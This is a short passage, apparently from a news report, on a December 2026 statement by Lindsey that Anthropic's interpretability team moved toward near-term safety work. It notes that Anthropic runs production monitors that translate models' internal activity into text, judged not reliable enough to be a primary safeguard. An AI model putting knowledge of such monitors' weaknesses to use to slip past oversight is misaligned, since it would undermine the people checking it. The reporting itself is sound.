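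In the same statement, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but researchers have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
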